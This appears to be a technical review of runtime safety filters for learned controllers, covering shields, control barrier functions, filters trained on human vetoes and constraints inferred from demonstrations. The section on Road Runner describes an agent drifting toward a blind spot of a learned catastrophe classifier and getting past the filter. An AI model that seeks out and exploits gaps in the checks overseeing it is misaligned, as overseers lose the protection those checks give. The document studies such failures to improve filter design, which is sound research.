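# Runtime safety filters that act on an uncertain, learned model of what is unsafe

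## What a safety filter does and what it has to know

A safety filter checks each action an automated agent proposes before it is carried out, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Engineers fit such filters to robots, drones and vehicles, and lately to software agents built on language models, because a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error is not guaranteed to behave safely. Classical filters rely on a rule for what counts as a violation and a model of how the world responds to actions, both written in advance. Many newer filters lack one or both. They rely on a notion of "unsafe" that an algorithm learned from human vetoes, demonstrations, labels or past experience, and must act on that notion even though it may be wrong.

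An agent's *policy* is a rule that picks a *proposed action* in every situation. The filter then passes an *executed action* to the environment. Usually the two actions are identical, but when the filter blocks the proposal, it executes a *fallback action* instead, such as braking or landing. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, split the filter into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it. None of this depends on how the policy works inside, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The same filter can therefore work with a neural network or a hand-written controller.

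Much of the theory describes the agent and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including everything that matters for what happens next. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent in that state. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step, and in reinforcement learning the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Reward measures progress on the task, and the filter handles safety separately.

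### Why a filter has to look ahead

The state of a car driving towards a wall can be described by its distance from the wall and its speed. In this example, the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. The *failure set* contains the states in which the violation has already happened, which here means that the car has hit the wall. A filter that guarded only this set would act too late. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), so if it is 30 metres from the wall, it will crash even under full braking. That state is in the *unsafe set*, which contains every state from which failure can no longer be prevented, including the failure set itself. Control engineers also call the unsafe set the backward reachable set or tube, because they compute it by working backwards from failure.

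A *safe set* is a set of states, all outside the failure set, that the system can stay in forever under some choice of actions. There are usually many such sets. For the car, the largest contains every state in which the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance. Another contains only the states in which the car is stopped short of the wall, but a car kept in that set can never move.

Once the designer has a safe set, the filter only needs to look one step ahead. Suppose it checks the car ten times a second. At 43 metres and 20 metres per second, holding the speed for a tenth of a second brings the car to 41 metres, where it can still stop, so the filter allows it. At 41 metres, the same action would bring the car to 39, so the filter brakes. For this to keep working, Wang and colleagues require the system to start inside a set that the fallback policy can keep it in, and the filter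 to reject every action that fails the monitor. The fallback then still works at every later step.

The quality of the fallback affects how early the filter has to intervene. Suppose the fallback brakes gently, at 2 metres per second every second. The car now needs 100 metres to stop, so the filter steps in at 100 metres, although a hard stop would have worked much later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes the general point that a filter with a weak fallback policy has to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states.

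When actions are continuous, as with steering and throttle, the filter can apply the smallest correction that keeps the system safe instead of braking hard at the last moment. Wang and colleagues compare this with switching to the fallback at the boundary. Switching restricts the policy least in principle, but it makes the motion jerky when the policy keeps driving the system to the edge of the safe set. Filters usually find the smallest correction with a *control barrier function*, which is non-negative on a safe set and gives a condition on the control that keeps the system inside.

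### Shields

When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, researchers usually call the filter a *shield*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Their shield needs a specification in temporal logic, which is a formal language for statements such as "the level never falls below one litre", and an abstraction of the environment, a coarse finite model of everything the environment might do. The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review by some of the same researchers, describes the procedure. An algorithm starts with the failure states. It adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some reply that leads into the collection, and it repeats this until the collection stops growing. In the states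 that remain, the agent can hold out forever, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to stay among them. (The review calls failure states "unsafe" and states of unavoidable failure "dangerous", which can confuse a reader who comes from control theory.)

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow with no outflow would add six litres, and by then it would be too late to close the valve.

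A shield placed before the learner acts as a *mask*, giving the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner acts by *replacement*, letting the policy choose any action and swapping an unsafe choice for a safe one. A mask leaves the final choice with the policy but requires a learning algorithm that accepts masks. Replacement works with any policy, including one that has finished training, but someone has to specify the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest value according to the policy's own estimates. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent rank its actions and the shield take the first safe one.

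Their guarantee is that, as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, no violation ever occurs, and the shield blocks an action only if the abstraction permits some course of events in which that action ends in a violation. This condition matters because the game counts any behaviour of the environment that the abstraction rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield offers no protection against it.

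Absolute safety is often too much to ask. A drone in gusty wind has some small chance of a collision whatever it does, and a shield that blocked every action with a non-zero chance of failure would leave it with nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore put a probability in place of the yes-or-no test. In the notation of Pranger and Könighofer, slightly simplified, the risk of taking action a in state s, with k steps to look ahead, is

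risk(s, a, k) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, k − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each, and m is the smallest chance of a violation that any policy could achieve in the remaining steps. The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky action. The code example looks 15 steps ahead with a threshold of 0.05.

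The formula optimistically assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. The horizon is a compromise. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often one, and that errors in the model may add up. But if the horizon is too short, the agent can enter a state where every action is bad.

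### Three actions under a known model

Suppose a delivery drone can climb, go round a building, or cut through a narrow gap. Under the known model, these actions have probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30 of causing a violation within the horizon. A filter with an absolute threshold of 0.05 allows the first two and blocks the third.

Könighofer and colleagues prefer a threshold relative to the safest action. An action passes if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest available risk, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, the limit is twice the lowest risk, or 0.02, and only the climb passes. With δ at 0.2, the limit is 0.05, and the result is the same as under the absolute rule. Alternatively, the shield can block any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by more than a fixed amount.

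These rules look interchangeable until conditions change. The table adds a storm, when every option is bad, and a calm day, when the climb carries no risk.

| Rule | Ordinary day: 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 | Storm: 0.20, 0.24, 0.30 | Calm: 0, 0.001, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, limit 0.05 | climb, detour | none, so the safest: climb | climb, detour |
| Ratio, δ = 0.5 | climb | all three | climb |
| Difference, at most 0.05 above the lowest | climb, detour | climb, detour | climb, detour |

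Könighofer and colleagues use the ratio rule because it always leaves the agent at least one action. But the rule doesn't suit a designer who wants a fixed ceiling on risk. It allows a 30 per cent risk in the storm and blocks a one-in-a-thousand risk on the calm day, because the limit is twice the risk of the safest action, which is zero that day.

The threshold affects how cautiously the agent behaves. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that delivers a package across a grid, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it flew around the buildings and earned a lower reward.

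A threshold on each decision does not cap the risk of a whole journey. Suppose the detour's entire 0.04 risk lies in the step itself and a safe course exists afterwards. The filter then allows the detour every time, and after 25 such choices the chance of at least one violation is about 64 per cent.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of fixing this by keeping a running account of risk. It proves that when the limit on total risk is strictly between zero and one, no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. In the counterexample, the limit is 0.5, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, is within the limit, while an agent that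 would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield can observe only the room the agent actually entered, so it must either block an acceptable agent or allow the one that is certain to fail. When the limit is zero, the classical shield achieves both aims.

Heck and colleagues also build shields with an explicit assumption about the room the agent did not enter. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about that room, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as the classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. So even with a perfect model, a designer has to choose whether to risk blocking too much or too little.

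### When the constraint is not known

Everything so far takes the model as given. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* states that the validity of its results depends only on the quality of the model. That is a strength in a small simulated world but a major limitation elsewhere. If the model marks a harmful state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it.

The failure set itself may be unknown. The wall's location is known, but the car should also stay off the neighbour's flower bed and keep a distance that its passengers find tolerable, and nobody has specified either of those boundaries. People can often recognise a violation or demonstrate good driving without being able to write the boundary down, so an algorithm has to infer it from their judgments or demonstrations.

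The designer may instead be certain of the failure set but not of the dynamics, which describe how the world moves. On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second, so the stopping distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres. The unsafe set grows even though the wall has not moved.

Data can mix these unknowns together. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm that infers constraints from safe demonstrations recovers the states in which failure is inevitable, rather than those in which it has happened. A careful driver avoids both. The learned boundary therefore depends on the vehicle that produced the data. A boundary inferred from a car with good brakes is wrong for a loaded lorry, even though both must avoid the same wall.

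The filter also has to know whether the present situation resembles the training data. If the car measures distance with a camera, fog can make the measurement wrong, and even an excellent model of walls and brakes will then be working from bad input. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) handles this with a monitor that flags when state estimates have become unreliable. Control then passes to a fallback policy that uses only the measurements that remain trustworthy. For example, the fallback can keep a flying vehicle motionless on the ground without the lost information. The flag is the weak point. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues warn in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that an unfamiliar input may produce a prediction with low variance, which would give no sign of a problem.

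All of these are forms of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. By contrast, the 0.04 for the drone's detour comes from the wind, which is random, and no amount of data will remove that randomness.

Designers can represent uncertainty in several ways, and their choice can determine whether the filter allows an action. For example, the car might be at 81 metres, travelling at 20 metres per second with uncertain braking strength, and the proposed action might be to hold that speed for another tenth of a second.

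- A point estimate with a margin takes the best guess, 5, and adds a buffer of, say, 10 metres. The car needs 50 metres and will have 79, so the proposal passes.
- An interval says only that the braking rate lies between 2.5 and 5. A filter that plans for the worst value needs 80 metres and blocks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the probabilistic shield to intervals of this kind.
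- A *posterior* assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses after seeing the data, perhaps 0.9 to strong brakes and 0.1 to weak ones. The proposal then carries a 0.1 chance of putting the car beyond rescue. A threshold of 0.05 blocks it and a threshold of 0.2 does not.
- An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same job, whose disagreement serves as the warning sign. *Conformal calibration* can set the alarm level, using held-out data, so that ordinary driving exceeds it at no more than a chosen rate.

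None of these helps if the truth is something the designer did not allow for. On ice, the braking rate may be 1, which is outside the interval and has zero probability under the posterior. Schoellig and colleagues report the same weakness in one common Bayesian method, which becomes overconfident when its chosen family of models does not fit the system.

### Two ways to be wrong

A filter can err by stopping a safe action, called a *false block*, or by passing an unsafe one, called a *missed violation*. For the car at 81 metres, blocking is a false block if the road is dry, and passing is a missed violation if it is wet. A *conservative* filter blocks many safe actions along with the unsafe ones, while a *permissive* filter blocks few safe actions. Moving the threshold or widening the margin reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better knowledge of the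 constraint, the dynamics or the current state.

Besides ignorance, false blocks also come from a weak fallback, as in the example of the gently braking car, and from rough computation. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues note that designers who apply shields to large environments have relied on coarse approximations, which can make the shield stricter than necessary.

False blocks are also harder to notice than missed violations. A missed violation tends to be noticed because it causes a collision, but a blocked action never runs, so usually nobody learns that it would have been safe. In a simulator, one can go back and try the blocked action. On a real road, the record contains only the actions the filter allowed, which makes it harder for the filter to improve from that record and for the policy behind it to learn.

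## A filter trained on a human overseer's vetoes

A person who can recognise a violation but can't write the boundary down can do the filtering at first, while a classifier learns to take over. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Atari games. Its agents are long obsolete, but the main failure of its filter had little to do with how good they were.

An action counts as catastrophic if the overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a learner driver, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic, but driving slowly would not. Beyond that, the overseer decides what is catastrophic, so the constraint model just predicts what the overseer would veto.

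An untrained agent played a slowed-down version of the game while one of the researchers watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The software recorded each state, the proposed action, and whether the overseer had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a standard image classifier, to predict whether the overseer would block an action. The classifier then permanently replaced the overseer, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

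The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted almost no missed violations and accepted false blocks to achieve this. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. This method is sensible, but it gives no estimate of how often the filter will miss a violation.

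They also chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Unlike the car that needs 40 metres to stop, these agents needed only one well-timed action to avoid a catastrophe, so the fallback actions could be crude.

| Game | Catastrophe | Fallback action | Catastrophes with the classifier in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | Move up | None |
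| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent chooses again; the filter never blocks the action with the lowest danger score | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The filter didn't appear to hurt the scores. Filtered agents improved faster and scored much better than agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. This comparison is weak, though, because in Road Runner the unblocked agent sometimes got stuck dying quickly and accumulated large negative rewards.

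The penalised agents also never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone stops seeing examples of it, and eventually tries entering it again. Even after the agent mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A filter of this kind therefore has to stay in place after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

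### How the agent found the blind spot

In Road Runner, reinforcement learning agents were known to learn to get themselves killed, because dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of Level 1, where they can earn more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. An early version of the classifier prevented this for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The classifier presumably didn't detect the danger because that position looks different from the rest of the game.

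The agent could learn to get past the filter without having any model of it. Suppose a game has 1,000 equally common ways to die, all of which earn many points, and the classifier recognises 999 of them. An agent that tries them at random gets past the filter once in 1,000 attempts. But training makes the blocked proposals rarer, because each brings a penalty, and makes the unrecognised death more common, because it brings points. Eventually, almost every dangerous proposal is the one that the classifier misses. The miss rate has risen from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent although the classifier hasn't changed and would still catch 99.9 per cent of the deaths in the original data.

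Average accuracy is an even worse guide, because catastrophes are rare. While the overseer was watching Pong, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so a classifier that never blocked anything would have been right 99.4 per cent of the time.

How strongly the agent drifts depends on how the missed catastrophes affect its reward. If a crash lowers the reward, ordinary learning discourages the crashes that the filter lets through. The danger is greatest when a catastrophe increases the reward, which is also when the filter matters most.

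An agent's attempts to act unsafely aren't enough on their own to make a filter fail, though. Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong classifier on an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the classifier still blocked every attempt. It also worked with agents that used other architectures and another learning algorithm. Presumably the rule "too close to the bottom" is simple enough for a small network to learn completely. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, and the training data contained too few kinds of them.

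Some of the labels were also wrong. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. At the lower rate, 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

### How rare misses add up

Even without drift, a small miss rate leads to many catastrophes if the agent makes enough dangerous proposals. A filter that misses 1 in 1,000 lets through about 100 of 100,000 dangerous proposals. If the misses are independent, the chance that it blocks all 100,000 is 0.999 to the power of 100,000, or roughly 1 in 10⁴³.

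For a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 2 million. These experiments had too little data to verify such a rate. The Pong training set contained 120 labelled catastrophes. If a classifier caught all of 120 new catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Labels cost human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

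time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes, or a little over four hours. The untrained agent needed only 166 observations per attempt because it often entered the zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, there were about 100,000 observations for every attempted catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Training a filter therefore takes longer when the agent is safer to begin with. The researchers suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them.

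The vetoes can also skew the filter's training data. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the others, so the overseer had little to veto there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that full coverage would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a video game.

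When the method worked, it still saved the overseer considerable time. The three-page conference version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) compares four hours of labelling in Space Invaders with an estimated 125 hours to oversee all of training. That version reports only Pong and Space Invaders and leaves out the game in which the filter failed.

In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that in many domains it might not be possible to hand over fully to the classifier. If an agent meets some situations only late in training, either the human overseer has to watch throughout, or something has to detect the new situation and bring the overseer back.

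### Learning from catastrophes that happened

A filter can also learn from the agent's own catastrophes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and forbid the agent to repeat it. The table masks the forbidden actions, and a default policy takes over in states where every action is forbidden.

If the labels are correct, the table never produces a false block and never allows the same mistake twice, but it can't prevent a mistake the first time. A neural network trained on the same pairs could generalise to new mistakes, but it would produce false blocks and might allow repeats. Shperberg and colleagues suggest a hybrid, with a table for known mistakes and a network for the rest, but they tested only the table.

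Shperberg and colleagues had to assume that the states are discrete, that the table fits in memory and that the agent learns immediately which action was catastrophic. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because the mistake is the action that took the agent into the unsafe set, which may have come several seconds before the crash. They propose finding that action by running a simulator backwards or by asking accident investigators.

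The test was a grid where lava sometimes covers some of the tiles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. It couldn't see the lava directly but received a code for the current layout. By design, every combination of layout and tile was a separate mistake, which made generalising impossible and strongly favoured a table. The agent with the table was the only one to converge quickly on the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they learned to hardly move.

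Agents can also share a table easily. Ten agents that pooled their mistakes reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. A fleet of vehicles would benefit from sharing only if different cars were sometimes in exactly the same state, which almost never happens when states are continuous.

### Filters with a stated miss rate

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) provides the number missing from the Atari experiments. A person watches runs of a robot's policy, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The filter stores the state at which each stopped run ended and raises an alert when the robot comes too close to one of those states.

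Conformal calibration sets the threshold for "too close". With 25 stopped runs, the algorithm measures the distance from each final state to its nearest neighbour among the other 24. For a miss rate of at most 20 per cent, it uses the 21st smallest of these distances as the alert radius. If the next failure comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, it will fall within that radius of an earlier one with probability at least 21/26, or about 81 per cent. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the unsafe region, and a poor measure of distance only causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues also subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

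In a simulated room with obstacles the planner had no information about, a quadcopter crashed in 52 per cent of the demonstration runs. With a filter built from 25 failures, it had no collisions in 50 test runs, though the alarm went off often. The method also worked from camera images, keeping the average miss rate below the chosen limit.

With N recorded failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is still 1/(N + 1). That is about 4 per cent for 25 failures, and a guarantee of 1 in 1,000 would take 999. The guarantee is an average over possible training sets, so a particular filter can miss more often.

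A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds for only one policy under one set of conditions. Feldman and colleagues calculate that, with 25 failures, a guaranteed maximum miss rate of 5 per cent rises to about 23 per cent if the distribution of failures shifts by 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In their simulation, the miss rate rose sharply when flights began in a half of the room where no training runs had started. It stayed near 5 per cent when a quarter of the training runs had started there.

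A filter can cause such a shift by itself. Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of using the learned region, with 50 flights for each. When they made the planner treat the region as an obstacle, the crash rate fell only from 52 to 32 per cent, and the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of the real obstacles, where the learned region had gaps. As in the Road Runner problem, optimizing around the region led to the parts of the danger that it didn't cover, even though this system wasn't learning.

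Their better solution runs the original planner unchanged until its planned path enters the region, then has a fallback controller steer towards a recorded safe flight. Crashes fell to 14 per cent. The calibration remains valid up to the alert because the planner's behaviour doesn't change before then. It may not remain valid for an agent that keeps learning, whose behaviour can change before any alert.

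*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that handles changing conditions by adjusting its switching rule in response to prediction errors. It had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Its guarantee limits the long-run rate of errors in the filter's uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't rule out a violation at any particular moment. The filter doesn't learn from human vetoes, but the same adjustment could help one that does.

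Human takeovers can also guide the policy without blocking any actions. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict when an operator would take over a robot hand, and discouraged the policy from entering those situations. At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 per cent of steps, compared with 11.3 per cent without the predictor. Each method was trained only once per task, and all the takeovers came from one operator, so the network may have learned that operator's habits along with the real dangers.

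*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) is the closest recent answer to Saunders's call for a detector of new situations. Its filter learns from failures and from demonstrations in which a person steers a robot arm out of trouble. For each proposed action, a network estimates the risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. The filter blocks the action if either estimate reaches its threshold, and a recovery policy trained on the human demonstrations takes over until the proposed actions pass again. With this filter, an unfamiliar part of the screen could trigger a block even if the predicted risk was low.

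In two simulated tasks and one in which a real robot inserted a USB plug, the filter reduced unsafe events by 13 to 57 per cent compared with an earlier recovery-based method. Shithil and Liu give no formal guarantee of zero violations. The uncertainty estimate comes from the same network as the risk estimate, so an action that the network wrongly treats as familiar can still get through.

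## A barrier filter built from constraints inferred from demonstrations

The filters in the previous section learned from vetoes and failures, so someone had to stop an agent just before a violation or let it happen. Demonstrations of safe behaviour are easier to collect, but they contain no violations, so an algorithm has to infer what is forbidden from what the expert avoided. A driver avoids most roads on any trip, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inverse constraint learning* uses reward to narrow down which choices were forbidden. If another route would have earned more reward and the expert still didn't take it, a constraint probably ruled it out.

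### Inferring a constraint from forgone reward

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats inferring constraints from demonstrations as a game between two players. Suppose the reward is for reaching a garage quickly, but the driver in the demonstrations always goes around the neighbour's flower bed.

1. The policy player trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. There is no constraint at first, so the policy drives straight across the flower bed.
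2. The constraint player chooses the constraint that penalises this policy most heavily relative to the expert. The policy crosses the flower bed and the expert doesn't, so the flower bed becomes forbidden.
3. The policy player trains again and perhaps cuts across the pavement instead. The constraint player then forbids the pavement too, and the game continues until no constraint separates the two drivers.

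Let J(π, r) be the total reward that policy π earns on average, and J(π, c) the total penalty it receives under a constraint c. The game looks for a policy that solves

minimise J(expert, r) − J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(expert, c) for every candidate c

The policy should earn as much reward as possible while staying at least as safe as the expert under every constraint that might be the true one. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found along the way produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more often. This holds even if the expert is not very good at the task.

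This guarantee covers only a policy trained on the same task, but a safety filter has to judge whatever any policy proposes, including actions in places the expert never went. Two constraints that differ only in those places fit the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues calculate that identifying the constraint everywhere would take as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 100 cells with four moves in each would require 400 experts, and the constraint would have to restrict every one of them.

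With a single task, the game tends to produce a constraint that forbids too much. Reinforcement learning algorithms often reward varied behaviour with an *entropy* bonus, so the policy player visits every reachable state at least occasionally. The constraint player can then tell it apart from the expert by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, including taking a safe street on the other side of the house.

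Demonstrations of other tasks help, because a driver going to the shops will use that street. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The algorithm learned false walls from demonstrations of one goal, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks came close to the real maze.

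### What the algorithm recovers

Qadri and colleagues found that this procedure recovers the unsafe set rather than the failure set. Their argument has two steps.

The first, Lemma 4.1, compares two experts with the same goals. One only has to stay out of the failure set, while the other has to stay out of the whole unsafe set, which contains the failure set. Their best policies are identical, because entering the unsafe set eventually leads to failure, so the first expert avoids it too. Safe demonstrations therefore can't reveal whether a driver was trying to avoid only the wall or also every state from which the car would hit it.

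The second step, Theorem 4.2, shows which of the two sets the algorithm returns. In the first round there is no constraint, and the entropy bonus makes the policy visit every state with some probability. The constraint player then trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

score(s) = log(how often the policy visits s ÷ how often the expert visits s)

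If the policy spends 2 per cent of its time in a state and the expert spends 1 per cent, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert never visits the state, the ratio has a zero denominator and the score is infinite. The theorem assumes that the expert visits every state outside the unsafe set with nonzero probability and never enters the unsafe set, so the states with infinite scores are exactly the unsafe ones.

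The theorem needs an exact solver, a classifier that can take any shape and, in effect, unlimited data. The hardest condition to meet is that the expert has visited every safe state. The classifier marks the states the expert never visits, and these include safe states unless that condition holds. Qadri and colleagues accept that a single task rarely provides such coverage, and rely on many tasks to provide it jointly.

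They tested the result on a simulated car steering round a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it about. One version of the car was agile, and the other could adjust its speed and turn only about half as fast. For each version, they trained a constraint on about 200 demonstrated trips and compared it with the true unsafe set, which they computed numerically on a grid of eight million states. Both the true unsafe set and the learned constraint were larger for the sluggish car. The learned constraints matched the true sets approximately, and they attribute the errors to parts of the space that the expert rarely visited.

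For the agile car, the unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two had gone unnoticed because earlier experiments mostly used agile systems.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

The learned constraint therefore depends on the brakes of the car that produced the data. The car in the opening section, which brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a car that brakes at 4 needs 50. If an engineer learns the constraint from the first car and installs it unchanged in the second, a filter that starts braking at the boundary will brake at 40 metres, which is 10 metres too late, and the car will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. If the engineer instead learns it from the second car and installs it in the first, the first car will stop safely but brake 10 metres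 earlier than necessary.

Qadri and colleagues analyse a different use of the constraint, in which the engineer trains a new policy that must always keep the second vehicle out of the learned set. This policy accounts for the second vehicle's own braking ability. To stay out of the learned set until it stops, the vehicle has to start braking at 50 metres, which is exactly the correct distance.

They predict that a policy trained this way will be too cautious whenever the constraint comes from a system with limited agility. The braking example shows that this is too pessimistic, because the policy is too cautious only when the constraint comes from a vehicle less agile than the new one. A policy for the first car would then have to keep 50 metres away although it needs only 40. If the constraint comes from a more agile vehicle, that vehicle's unsafe set lies inside the new vehicle's, so staying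 out of it forever requires no extra caution.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. With these two cars, the result would be the constraint of the car with better brakes. The result would come close to the wall itself only if one of the vehicles could stop almost instantly.

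### Finding the nearest permitted control

So far the constraint only sorts states into safe and unsafe. To make small corrections to a continuous control such as throttle or steering, a filter also needs to know how quickly the system is approaching the boundary. A control barrier function provides this. It is a function B that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it, and in every state of that set at least one available control u has to satisfy

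rate of change of B under u ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set B is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary B is zero and may not fall at all. A system that starts inside the set and always obeys the condition therefore stays inside.

The rate of change depends on the dynamics. Most barrier filters assume that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, so that the control enters linearly. Writing ∇B for the slope of B, the filter solves

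minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0

The filter finds the permitted control closest to the one the policy proposed. This is a *quadratic program*, because it minimises a squared distance under linear conditions, and computers solve such problems quickly. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) report about 1,000 solutions per second in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*.

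For the car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a suitable B is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or d − v²/10. With α at 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the condition sets these limits on acceleration:

| Distance to the wall | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

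At 60 metres from the wall, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the policy proposes to hold its speed, but does not change a proposal to brake at 3 m/s². A larger α makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. With α at 2, the car can hold its speed until it is 50 metres from the wall.

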